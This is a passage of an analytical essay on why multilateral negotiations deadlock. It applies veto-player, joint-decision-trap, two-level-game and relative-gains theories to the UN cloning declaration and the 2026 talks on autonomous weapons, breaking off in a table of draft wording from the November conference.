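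States disagreed even about the declaration, which called on them to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they were incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Russia's delegate voted for the text and said he hoped states would leave room for therapeutic cloning. Britain's delegate voted against it because it could be read as a call for a total ban. Belgium's proposal to replace one of the main paragraphs failed in committee by only 55 votes to 52, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). The committee then approved the declaration in February 2005 by 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it in March.

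### Better terms, or no treaty?

This would have been a contest over terms only if both camps had preferred either convention to none. Britain said plainly that it did not. A government might say this to get better terms, but there was good evidence that Britain was not bluffing. Therapeutic cloning was already legal there under strict regulation, and members of Parliament had voted three to one for this policy. Japan also decided during the talks to permit such research.

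That left Belgium's narrower convention. It would have let Costa Rica and its allies keep their own bans while obliging other countries to outlaw reproductive cloning. But the advocates of a total ban had reasons to think it worse than no convention. It would have given research cloning a place in international law, and by Costa Rica's argument the research would also have spread the skills needed to clone a child. In Fearon's model, by contrast, states have nothing to bargain over when only one of two agreements can work, so they adopt it at once.

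Neither Costa Rica nor Portugal, which also defended the total ban in October 2004, said it preferred no treaty to a partial one. They may still have hoped to win later. After the final vote, Nigeria's and Libya's delegates described the declaration as a step towards a convention against all cloning, according to the United Nations. Countries also changed position during the talks. In 2003 Spain's delegate called a ban urgent and opposed delay. By March 2005, after a change of government, Spain favoured therapeutic cloning and voted against the declaration. Both camps could therefore hope that elections elsewhere would go their way, which made waiting more attractive.

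Some governments were more flexible than the leaders of the two camps. Norway and Canada had banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the declaration. Norway's delegate said he would have accepted a declaration that everyone supported. Germany's delegate voted in favour but complained that fewer than half of the members had supported the text, and hoped that consensus would be possible in later years. A narrower convention would not have required Norway or Canada to change their laws, so they might well have joined one.

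In November 2004, the United States gave up on a treaty banning all human cloning. Belgium's draft, which would have banned only reproductive cloning, was still available. If the advocates of a total ban had only been holding out for better terms, we would expect them to have accepted it then, to at least make reproductive cloning illegal in the countries that joined. Instead they chose a non-binding declaration. Their choice shows that they put a statement of their principles ahead of a binding ban on the practice everyone condemned, though it does not prove that they would have preferred no treaty at all to the narrower one. There was probably no treaty that both Britain and the leading advocates of a total ban would have signed.

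## The view that the veto is to blame

Some political scientists blame deadlock on the decision rule. When a coalition decides by consensus, a minority can block what the majority wants. Members of a parliament may disagree as deeply as the governments at a treaty conference, but parliaments still pass laws because the majority can outvote the rest. These political scientists argue that under a different rule, the same governments with the same wishes could often have acted.

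### The joint-decision trap

In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf asked why the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had neither grown into a federal state nor collapsed. He had seen a similar stalemate in West Germany, where the federal and regional (Länder) governments jointly ran programmes for hospitals, universities and farms. He traced both stalemates to the same two conditions: central decisions depended directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that agreement had to be unanimous or nearly so.

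His main European example was farm policy, which began as a deal between France and West Germany. French farms were productive and French food was cheap, so France wanted to sell to the whole Community. German farmers charged more and feared the competition. The compromise satisfied both countries by opening the market to French farmers while keeping prices close to the German level, through levies on imports and a promise to buy unsold produce at a guaranteed price. Farmers then produced far more than people would buy. The subsidies grew from about 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984, or 65 percent of the Community's spending, but small farmers in poor areas still struggled.

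By the time governments realised how much the common farm policy would cost, they could no longer easily change it. When they first negotiated, failure would have left each country with its own farm policy, so a deal had to improve on that for everybody. Once the common policy was in place, it continued unless every member agreed to change it, so a single member that still preferred it could keep it going. Members had also given up much of their freedom to act alone, because separate national policies would have undermined the common market.

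The veto better explains why the policy lasted than why governments chose it. Scharpf thought the decision to support prices instead of paying farmers directly was probably inevitable, given the founders' protectionist traditions.

### Bargaining and problem-solving

Unanimity need not lead to such results. Scharpf thought that much depends on how members try to reach agreement. In what he called bargaining, each government pursues its own interests and accepts a deal only if it does at least as well as it would with no agreement. In problem-solving, members look for the policy that best serves a common goal, and may make uncompensated sacrifices. To do this, they have to separate the question of what to do from that of who bears the burden.

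West German aid to poorer regions began in something like the problem-solving style. By the early 1970s, the governments had agreed on economic criteria for subsidies and used statistical models to choose the areas that qualified, most of them along the eastern border or in places with little industry. Then a recession struck the old industrial regions, which had previously been too prosperous to qualify. Unemployment there became much worse than in many of the subsidised areas, but the governments receiving the money would now accept no less than they already had. The federal government therefore had to pay for new programmes on top of the old ones.

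Problem-solving requires trust, because members can easily mistake an honest disagreement for a betrayal of the common goal. A shared sense of vulnerability helps, as it has in some of Europe's smaller states, and so does economic growth, which lets everyone gain at once. Bargaining requires none of these, so coalitions tend to fall back on it. But bargaining works badly when a proposal's drawbacks are certain and its benefits are vague, as they usually are when governments consider restraining a technology early.

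### Why members keep the arrangement

A government that disliked the arrangement could threaten to leave. Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both won significant changes this way. West Germany paid more into the Community's budget than it got back, but a German threat to leave would not have been credible, because the other members knew that its manufacturers needed the common market.

Changing the decision rule was no easier, because every government with a veto had to consent. Even governments that wanted the Community to do more were reluctant to give up their own vetoes. More sceptical governments would rather accept a policy they disliked than lose control over later decisions.

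In West Germany the arrangement even strengthened itself. During the 1970s the federal government urgently needed the Länder's help against unemployment and inflation. The Länder never refused outright, which might have made their veto a political issue. They compromised on policy in return for more money and control. The federal government preferred each compromise to a constitutional fight, but together the compromises weakened it. Its share of public revenue fell from 53 percent in 1970 to 48 percent in 1983.

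Scharpf called such an arrangement a "local optimum" for those with the power to change it. Small reforms would make at least one of them worse off, and a reform large enough to help would impose short-term losses on many or all of them. Voters put little pressure on any government because they cannot tell which one is responsible for the result.

Scharpf limited the argument to lasting arrangements that members cannot easily leave, and excluded one-off negotiations. Members of a conference drafting a first treaty, like the one on cloning, can still act alone if it fails, so the conference is not a trap in this sense. The trap matters more once a treaty exists and has to be updated as the technology changes.

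### Five governments and one scale

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis offers a more general theory that also covers first agreements. He wrote mainly about national governments and the European Union, but his reasoning applies wherever several players must consent to a change. The win-set, meaning the set of outcomes that all of them would accept in place of the status quo, shrinks as the number of veto players rises, as their preferences move further apart and as each becomes more united internally. When the win-set is small, large departures from the status quo are impossible.

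Suppose five governments are deciding how strictly to control a technology, on a scale from 0 (no controls) to 10 (a complete ban). Their ideal levels are 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal.

If there are no controls yet, the status quo is 0. The government whose ideal is 1 accepts only levels below 2, because those are closer to its ideal than 0 is. Unanimity therefore rules out any level of 2 or higher, although the other four governments all want at least 4. If four votes are enough, those four can outvote the government at 1. The least willing of them has an ideal of 4 and prefers anything below 8 to having no controls.

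With a status quo of 3, unanimity allows no change, because the government at 1 wants weaker controls and the other four want stricter ones. A four-vote rule still allows an increase, but only up to 5, because the status quo is now one point from the ideal of the government at 4.

| Status quo | Levels that five votes allow | Levels that four votes allow | Levels that three votes allow |
|---|---|---|---|
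| 0 | Below 2 | Below 8 | Up to 10 |
| 3 | No change | Between 3 and 5 | Between 3 and 9 |
| 5 | No change | No change | Between 5 and 7 |

Under unanimity, the governments cannot change a status quo that lies anywhere from 1 to 9, because one of the two at the ends will always object. The vetoes of the three in the middle add no further obstacle, since any change that both ends accept also suits everyone in between. Tsebelis says the players at the ends "absorb" the others. Changing the status quo may therefore be no harder in a large conference than in a small one that already contains the same two extremes.

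The right to propose matters too. Suppose the status quo is 0, four votes are enough, and one government can present a text for the others to accept or reject. The government at 4 would get 4, and the government at 9 would get almost 8. Under unanimity neither could get as much as 2, so it would matter much less who drafted the text.

The example makes vetoes look stronger than they often are, because its governments cannot offer each other anything outside the scale. Tsebelis also left out promises on other issues, since almost any outcome becomes possible if players can trade them. Diplomats do trade such promises, as they did at the Bonn summit. The example also makes majority voting look too effective, since the government at 1 can still stay out of a treaty after losing the vote.

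### Rules that lapse and rules that stand

A veto preserves whatever policy applies if members fail to agree, whether strict or lax. Tsebelis uses this to explain why countries with many veto players can have very different budgets. Vetoes help keep deficits high in Italy, which is used to them, and low in Switzerland. He therefore takes no position on whether it is good for a political system to make change difficult.

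Suppose the five governments have adopted controls at level 5. If the controls stand until all five agree to repeal them, the government at 1 cannot weaken them, because the others will refuse. If the controls instead lapse after ten years unless all five renew them, failure to agree means a return to 0, so the government at 1 will refuse to renew anything as strict as 2. The same unanimity rule keeps the controls at 5 in the first case and lowers them to below 2 in the second. If four votes were enough for renewal, the controls could stay at 5, because the government at 4 prefers 5 to 0.

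European farm policy had both kinds of default. The policy stayed in force until governments repealed it, but the money for it would run out unless every government agreed to increase the budget. By 1984, costs had outgrown the available money, and Britain and West Germany, the two large net contributors, had an opportunity to resist an increase. Because the policy faced bankruptcy and Britain might leave, governments agreed to limit milk production. West Germany promptly compensated its farmers with national subsidies, which the common policy was supposed to have replaced.

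Negotiators who write a new treaty have to choose between permanent rules and rules that lapse unless renewed. A government may refuse to sign a permanent rule if it fears that the danger will turn out to be smaller than expected. A rule that lapses is easier to accept, but every renewal gives a holdout another chance to demand concessions. The ozone treaty reduced this difficulty by allowing a large majority to tighten some of its limits.

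### What changed in Europe after 1987

The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, offers some evidence on the effect of voting rules. Governments stopped insisting on unanimity on many subjects and began to decide by a qualified majority, a threshold well above half of the votes. They then adopted hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) presents this as an example of what happens when many separate vetoes disappear.

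Scharpf had predicted that relaxing the rule might make little difference. In the introduction to *Community and Autonomy* (2010), he admitted that, to his shame, he had not anticipated the surge of legislation. But the legal position had changed along with the voting rule. Since the late 1970s, the European Court of Justice had been striking down national product rules that kept out imports, so a government that blocked a common standard could no longer count on keeping its own. Scharpf argues in *De-Constitutionalization and Majority Rule* (2016) that even governments less enthusiastic about free markets came to prefer common standards to the uncertainty of leaving the matter to judges. Some of the new laws might therefore have passed even under unanimity.

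Scharpf reconsidered his theory in a 2006 article, "The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited". As he summarised it four years later, the basic model still held wherever its conditions were met, but they were not met everywhere. The European Central Bank and the Court could make important decisions without asking national governments. Even where governments had vetoes, they did not always block each other or settle for the least willing member's terms.

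How easily governments agreed depended largely on the subject. Governments with high safety standards for products and governments with low ones both wanted a common standard, because different standards kept their goods out of each other's markets. They found it harder to agree on how factories should operate or treat their workers, because countries with low standards had a cost advantage that a common rule would remove. Both kinds of law needed broad agreement among governments, so the voting rule cannot explain the difference. A treaty to restrain a technology resembles the harder kind whenever a member would gain an advantage from having no agreement.

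Negotiators also found ways around vetoes. They combined unrelated issues in one package, moved a dispute to another forum, or referred it to heads of government, who could make concessions their ministers could not. Scharpf concluded in 2016 that Europe had more effective legislation than a simple veto-player model would predict, though governments still struggled to act when their interests diverged sharply.

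### What consensus protects

Defenders of consensus start from the harm that a majority can do. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh this harm against the effort of reaching agreement. They argue in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* that the harm a person can expect from other people's decisions falls as the number of people who must agree rises. It reaches zero under unanimity, because nobody will knowingly consent to being harmed. But a higher threshold also takes more time and haggling. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they note that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if time and haggling were all that mattered.

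Suppose that a government in a coalition of five expects the following costs, in arbitrary units.

| Votes required | Expected harm from others' decisions | Cost of reaching decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

This government would choose a simple majority. If every harm in the second column were six times as large, it would choose unanimity, because the total would be 10, compared with 11 for the four-vote rule. This may be why governments that would never let foreigners vote on their weapons accept majority decisions on postal rates. According to *The Rule of Unanimity*, a rational person would always want unanimous consent if reaching a decision took no time or effort.

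Powerful states often have the most to lose from being outvoted, and they can usually do without the coalition. Defenders of the veto argue that it gives these states a reason to stay. The history of the European Community partly supports this. Its founding governments wanted the benefits of a common market but did not intend to give up control, and reluctant members later let the Community take on more tasks while they kept firm control over its decisions. They might have agreed to less without the veto.

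Consensus may also improve compliance. Most coalitions rely on their members to carry out decisions, as the Community did because it had no local offices of its own. A government that has accepted a rule can defend it more easily at home and has less reason to evade it than an outvoted government does, as Britain's response to the cloning declaration showed.

### Agreements with little in them

In arguing for unanimity, Buchanan and Tullock count the harm that collective decisions do to a member, but not the harm of failing to decide. If a dangerous technology spreads while talks continue, the governments that wanted controls are harmed too, and without their consent. The political scientist Rae (1975) argued more generally that nobody can avoid being vulnerable to the authority of others, and that a universal right of consent is therefore impossible. In the five-member example, a veto protects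 the government at 1 from strict controls but exposes the other four to the consequences of weak ones.

High compliance is not worth much either if the agreement requires little, as Downs and colleagues pointed out. West German school reform shows how negotiation can weaken a plan. In the 1970s, the federal government and the more progressive Länder drafted an ambitious plan for schools, which needed the approval of nine of the eleven regional premiers. When they could not get it, they negotiated over weaker and weaker versions while public interest faded and money ran short. They gave up in 1982, by which time even the expansion of education that both sides wanted had suffered.

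Officials in other fields had learned to avoid such fights and made agreement their main goal. They often divided federal money by population, regardless of need. This offended nobody and the agreements held, but much of the money did little good. In the hospital programme, for example, some Länder built more beds where they already had enough, because otherwise they would have lost their share.

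These officials often sought near-unanimity even where the law allowed a majority to decide. Länder that would have gained by siding with the federal government held back until almost all the others agreed, because the Länder had a common interest in not letting it play them off against each other. A coalition could therefore formally abolish the veto and still wait for its least willing members to agree.

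In 2016 Scharpf proposed letting a simple majority make European laws while allowing individual countries to opt out. This would protect a minority without letting it stop everyone else. But while many European laws can work without one country, a treaty to restrain a weapon loses much of its value if the leading developer opts out.

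## The view that some governments cannot agree or do not want to

A government with a veto may block an agreement because it wants to sign but cannot get approval at home, or because it is free to sign but prefers no agreement. Its delegates can behave the same way in either case. The other governments need to know which it is, because a concession may help a government win over its parliament but will not persuade one that does not want a treaty on any terms.

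### Governments that cannot deliver

Putnam described diplomacy as a game that leaders play at two tables. They negotiate with foreign leaders at one and with their own ministries, parties, legislators and interest groups at the other, because they need domestic support to carry out a deal. Robert Strauss, who represented the United States in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, said he had spent as much time negotiating with American industry, unions and Congress as with other countries.

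Suppose two governments are negotiating how strictly to control a technology, on the same scale from 0 to 10 as in the five-government example. One would accept any level from 2 to 6 and the other any level from 4 to 8, so they could agree on anything from 4 to 6. But the first government also needs its legislature's approval, and the legislature accepts only levels from 2 to 3, so no agreement is possible even though neither government has changed its position.

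If the negotiators misjudge the legislature, they may sign an agreement at 5 that the legislature then rejects. This is involuntary defection, the danger that worried the negotiators at Bonn. In the Kennedy Round, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, and Congress refused to ratify the change. Fear of such a failure can by itself prevent a deal. In the mid-1980s, West German officials' doubts that the Reagan administration could get a promised deficit cut through American politics, however sincere the president was, held up economic cooperation.

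Governments find it harder to win approval at home for an agreement when the rules require a large majority, or when voters and interest groups would lose little if the talks failed. Putnam therefore expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements than smaller, more dependent ones, and to bargain harder over those they did make.

Divided opinion at home can make an international agreement easier to reach. Suppose 45 percent of legislators would accept only treaty A, another 45 percent would accept only treaty B, and the remaining 10 percent would accept either. Each treaty would get 55 percent of the vote, so the negotiator could sign whichever one the other governments preferred. If 90 percent would accept only A, the legislature would be more united but would reject B.

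Foreign negotiators can also try to win over domestic groups themselves. In 1977 Italian unions and left-wing parties strongly opposed the International Monetary Fund's demands for austerity. The Fund's negotiator consulted them directly and put more emphasis on long-term investment and recovery, without dropping the short-term demands. The Communists supported the revised agreement at first, but their support collapsed when the party's factions turned against each other.

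### Exaggerating the limits

A negotiator who cannot concede more is harder to pressure, so negotiators are tempted to exaggerate the limits they face at home. Suppose the legislature in the example would actually accept anything up to 6, but the government wants controls as weak as possible. If its negotiator claims that the legislature will reject anything above 4.5, and the partner believes this, the only levels left are those from 4 to 4.5, which is what the government wanted. But if the negotiator claims a limit of 3, the partner will conclude that no deal is possible and may leave, so the false claim can itself cause a deadlock.

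Real negotiators do use this tactic, and the limits they cite are often genuine. During the talks over the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. In the 1954 talks on Trieste, a city that both Italy and Yugoslavia claimed, Italy's weak government warned that it could lose the next election without some gain there. A British negotiator recalled that this argument almost always worked.

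Such claims are hard to check, because governments understand their own politics better than outsiders do. Putnam found that even allied negotiators at the Bonn summit of 1978 were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics. A government can make its claim more believable by putting a draft to its legislature and letting the legislature reject it. Before Bonn, President Carter took the less drastic step of sending Senator Robert Byrd to see the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and later explained his political problems to Schmidt in person. Carter convinced Schmidt that he could not lift oil price controls at once but could do so by 1981. An entrenched dictatorship has more trouble making such claims believable, because foreigners doubt that anyone at home can stop it.

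A leader may also be the real obstacle. In 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American public and the Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France were willing to accept. Putnam concluded that President Woodrow Wilson himself vetoed this version, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." Wilson had campaigned across the country for the treaty, but he preferred no treaty to the version he could have got ratified.

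### Governments that prefer no agreement

Some governments want no agreement at all, as in the game of Deadlock. A state that leads in a technology may value the benefits more than it fears the risks. It may also worry that a treaty would help its rivals more than itself.

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the American political scientist Joseph Grieco defended realism, the school of thought that expects states to distrust each other because no world government protects them. He argued that a state cares about relative gains, meaning how its own gains compare with its partners'. A partner that gains more becomes relatively stronger, and it may later become an enemy. A state may therefore refuse an agreement that would bring it large gains if it expects others to gain even more.

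Grieco also gave a formula in which a state subtracts from its own gain some multiple of the gap between its partner's gain and its own. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that this formula is more favourable to cooperation than Grieco's words. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and the multiple is 0.7, the result is 25 minus 24.5, or 0.5, so the state would still accept even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout also objected that Grieco neglected the status quo. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. By the same reasoning, a government frightened enough of a technology should tolerate a treaty that favours its rival.

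Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replied that the concern can seriously impede cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more of them. A simple calculation, which is not Snidal's own, illustrates the two-state case. A state gains 5 from an agreement and its rival gains 8. The state subtracts 0.7 of the others' average gain from its own and accepts if the result is above zero. Here the result is −0.6, so it refuses.

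| Other members and their gains | Average gain of the others | Result for the state | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival gains 8 | 8 | −0.6 | Refuses |
| Rival gains 8, three partners gain 5 each | 5.75 | About 1.0 | Accepts |
| Rival and three partners gain 8 each | 8 | −0.6 | Refuses |

The additional partners change the decision only because they gain less than the rival and the state cares about them as much as it does about the rival. If the rival counted for 80 percent of the average and the three partners together for 20 percent, the average in the second row would be 7.4 and the result would be about −0.2, so the state would refuse. Snidal accepted that relative gains may still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are far more important than the others, as in the rivalry between the United States and China over AI.

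Other scholars doubted how far Snidal's reply extends. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that states compare percentages rather than amounts. If a country with an economy of 100 gains 5 and a rival with an economy of 50 gains 4, the rival has grown faster, by 8 percent against 5, and is now larger relative to the first country. Mosher added that new states now usually come from the breakup of old ones, and found that under these assumptions having more states often does not remove concerns about relative gains. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, claims that Snidal's conclusions are wrong for public goods among many states, which would include safety from a dangerous technology. However, the summary bases this claim on the applicant's own master's dissertation.

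Even between two states, a concern for relative gains need not lead to Deadlock. In the stag hunt described earlier, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, mutual refusal is worth 1, and a state that refuses alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. If each state subtracts 0.7 of the other's payoff from its own, mutual restraint falls to 0.9 and mutual refusal to 0.3, but refusing alone is still worth 2. Each state is now tempted to cheat, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Both still prefer mutual restraint to mutual refusal, so both would benefit from an agreement that prevented cheating.

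Concern about relative gains may also slow an agreement without preventing it. Ebina (海老名, 2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス*, simulated two governments that negotiate repeatedly and choose in each round how tough a negotiator to send. When neither minded the other's gains, they got 74 percent of the way to an efficient agreement in the first round. When each subtracted 0.9 of the other's gain from its own, they got only 20 percent of the way in the first round and 77 percent after ten. They made no progress only when each counted the other's gain as an equal loss to itself. But governments that mind each other's gains also have less reason to return for another round, so real talks might end long before the tenth.

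### Telling inability from unwillingness

If a holdout names terms it would accept, that is some evidence that it wants an agreement. A government with a difficult legislature has good reason to explain what would pass, as Carter did with the date of 1981, because its partners may be able to offer it. A government that wants no agreement has less reason to be specific, since someone might meet its terms. But it could also name terms it knows the others will refuse, so the terms count as evidence only if at least some of the others could plausibly accept them.

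Another test is whether a government that blames its legislature changes its position once an election removes the opposition there. In the example above, if a new legislature accepted levels up to 6, a government that had been telling the truth would now sign at 4 or 5. If it found a new excuse, it was probably unwilling from the start. The test works best when the same leader stays in office, because a new leader may want something different. Spain changed sides on cloning after a change of government, but this does not show that the previous government had been unable to agree. The test is also of little use for countries where the domestic opposition never changes.

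Obstructing procedure as well as substance can also suggest that a government does not want an agreement. A negotiator who wants a treaty but cannot yet get one ratified will usually want the talks to continue, because they may produce a version that would pass. A government that prefers no agreement has reason to fight over the agenda and the mandate, before there is a popular text that it would have to reject in public. At the 2026 weapons talks, Russia blocked the agenda, while the United States hesitated over a binding protocol. But governments also delay for tactical reasons. Belgium and its allies voted to postpone the cloning talks in 2003 although they had set out their terms in a draft treaty, which counts against the idea that they wanted no treaty.

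There is a strong case that a government does not want an agreement when it names no realistic terms, does not change its position after its domestic obstacles disappear, and keeps trying to stop the talks from starting. None of these signs is conclusive alone. If the signs conflict, the government may be holding out for a better offer, or its ministries may disagree about what they want.

### Can preferences explain anything?

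One objection is that this view can explain any outcome, because an analyst can infer what a state wanted from whether it signed. The calculation with the rival has this weakness. With one rival, the state refuses if it subtracts more than 0.625 of the rival's gain and accepts if it subtracts less. An analyst can therefore choose 0.7 after a refusal or 0.6 after a signature, and match the outcome without learning anything about the state.

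*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, makes a similar complaint about the whole debate. Following the political scientist Robert Powell, it argues that the two schools use the same basic game but assume that states have different preferences, and that observing what states do cannot settle which assumption is right. Powell also thought that the schools had confused cause and effect. How much a state minds a rival's gains depends on how dangerous its situation is, so that concern needs to be explained too.

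Defenders of this view can reply that an analyst can commit to the signs before the talks begin by writing down which terms would count as serious, which domestic changes ought to move the government, and which procedural steps it would support if it wanted a treaty. The government's conduct could then prove the analyst wrong. Powell's point suggests a similar test for relative gains. An analyst could estimate beforehand how easily a rival could turn its gains into military strength, and expect the state to worry more about those gains when this is easier.

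The illustration also gives a prediction if the analyst fixes the weight in advance. At a weight of 0.7, the state would refuse a two-party agreement but accept the one with three more partners. At 0.6 it would accept both, and at 0.9 it would refuse both. Nobody can measure such weights precisely, but if a state kept refusing even as more partners joined who gained little, that would be evidence against the prediction at 0.7.

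## Consensus rule or powerful objectors: the talks on autonomous weapons

When the talks on autonomous weapons stalled in November 2026, campaigners blamed both the consensus rule and the governments that used it. What to do next depends on which was the obstacle. If it was the rule, the same governments could have produced a useful treaty by voting, but if it was the objectors, a vote would only have produced a treaty that the leading military powers refused to join.

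### The weapons and the convention

A News explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, because the weapon selects its own targets. A drone whose pilot chooses each target by remote control is not autonomous, and an autonomous weapon does not have to use AI.

Governments have long disagreed about how to define autonomous weapons, and the definition determines how much of each country's arsenal an agreement would affect. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include only weapons that identify, select and attack targets on their own, because a looser definition might include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The United States, Russia,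 China and Israel wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition. Most governments wanted to drop it so that the rules would also cover weapons that only injure people or damage property.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which governments add protocols, most of them on one type of weapon. It has five so far, and each binds only the states that choose to join it. But both negotiating and adopting a protocol require consensus, so a single government can block one that it could have declined to join.

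### From principles to agreed elements

Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a group of governmental experts took them over in 2017. By 2019 the group had agreed on some general principles, including that international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty. In *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing the negotiations. It counted 40 countries that had called for new law. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal attracted little support. The conference gave the experts ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate … possible measures".

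In 2023 the parties agreed to give the group a more specific task. It was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, *Final report*, 2025). The last phrase allowed governments to work on the content before deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a draft and revised it over 30 days of meetings in three years.

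Meanwhile, the convention was struggling with routine business. In September 2025, none of the three regional groups could find a candidate to chair the convention's annual meeting. A Ugandan diplomat eventually took the job on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and have no general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

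The experts adopted their elements by consensus in September 2026. In den Bosch summarised them at a preparatory meeting a few days later, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and call for human judgement and control to ensure that its use is lawful. They also cover ways to reduce risks and hold people accountable.

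States had removed a lot from the text to reach consensus. Earlier in the year, Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The final version omitted ethics, the design and development of weapons, and whether their behaviour is predictable and explainable. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

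By then, campaigners counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, up from the 66 that Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted in August. Those 70 make up 55 percent of the convention's 128 parties, enough for a simple majority but well short of the 86 that a two-thirds rule would require if every party voted.

### The votes in New York

The United Nations General Assembly, where no state has a veto, also debates autonomous weapons. Its resolutions cannot create treaty obligations, but they can start negotiations. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes on a text first, and the full Assembly usually votes several weeks later.

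| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Full Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The first figure comes from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the next two come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported the 2025 committee vote, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the Assembly vote that followed on 1 December.

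The October 2026 vote took place in the First Committee, according to a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross that A News quotes, though some news reports describe it simply as a General Assembly vote. It should therefore be compared with the 156 votes in the committee a year earlier, since totals can change between the committee and the Assembly even when the text does not. In 2023 support fell by 12 votes between the two.

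The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the 2026 text. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained, according to the AFP report *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* in The Straits Times.

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one. Bruun and colleagues suggest that the change of administration, rising international tension and the text itself all contributed to the switch. But according to Human Rights Watch, in 2024 the United States already strongly opposed starting treaty negotiations, and that year's resolution left them out for that reason. The 2025 text mentioned "future negotiations", and the 2026 text called for them. The US vote therefore changed more than the US position on a treaty.

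The 163 votes also overstate support for a binding treaty. The Red Cross describes the resolution as a call "to negotiate an instrument", which could be non-binding, so a government could vote for it while opposing a treaty.

### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened with a procedural dispute over observers' speaking rights. The European Union attends the convention's meetings as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that Russia wanted to confine observers to one slot at the end of the day and to end that slot as soon as any party complained that an observer had been political. Ireland, speaking as president of the EU's Council, called this "a prospective veto" on what observers could say. The United States also criticised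 the conditions.

The week before the review conference, two annual meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting an agenda because of this dispute. The same dispute halted the conference before noon on its opening day, Monday 16 November. Delegates continued behind closed doors and eventually turned to autonomous weapons, but never reviewed how governments were applying the existing protocols. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called this "very unfortunate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

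Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*, reported that they wanted a treaty within a year. According to Løvold, about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline, while a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

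The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. He describes how the text changed from day to day.

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
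| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
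| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

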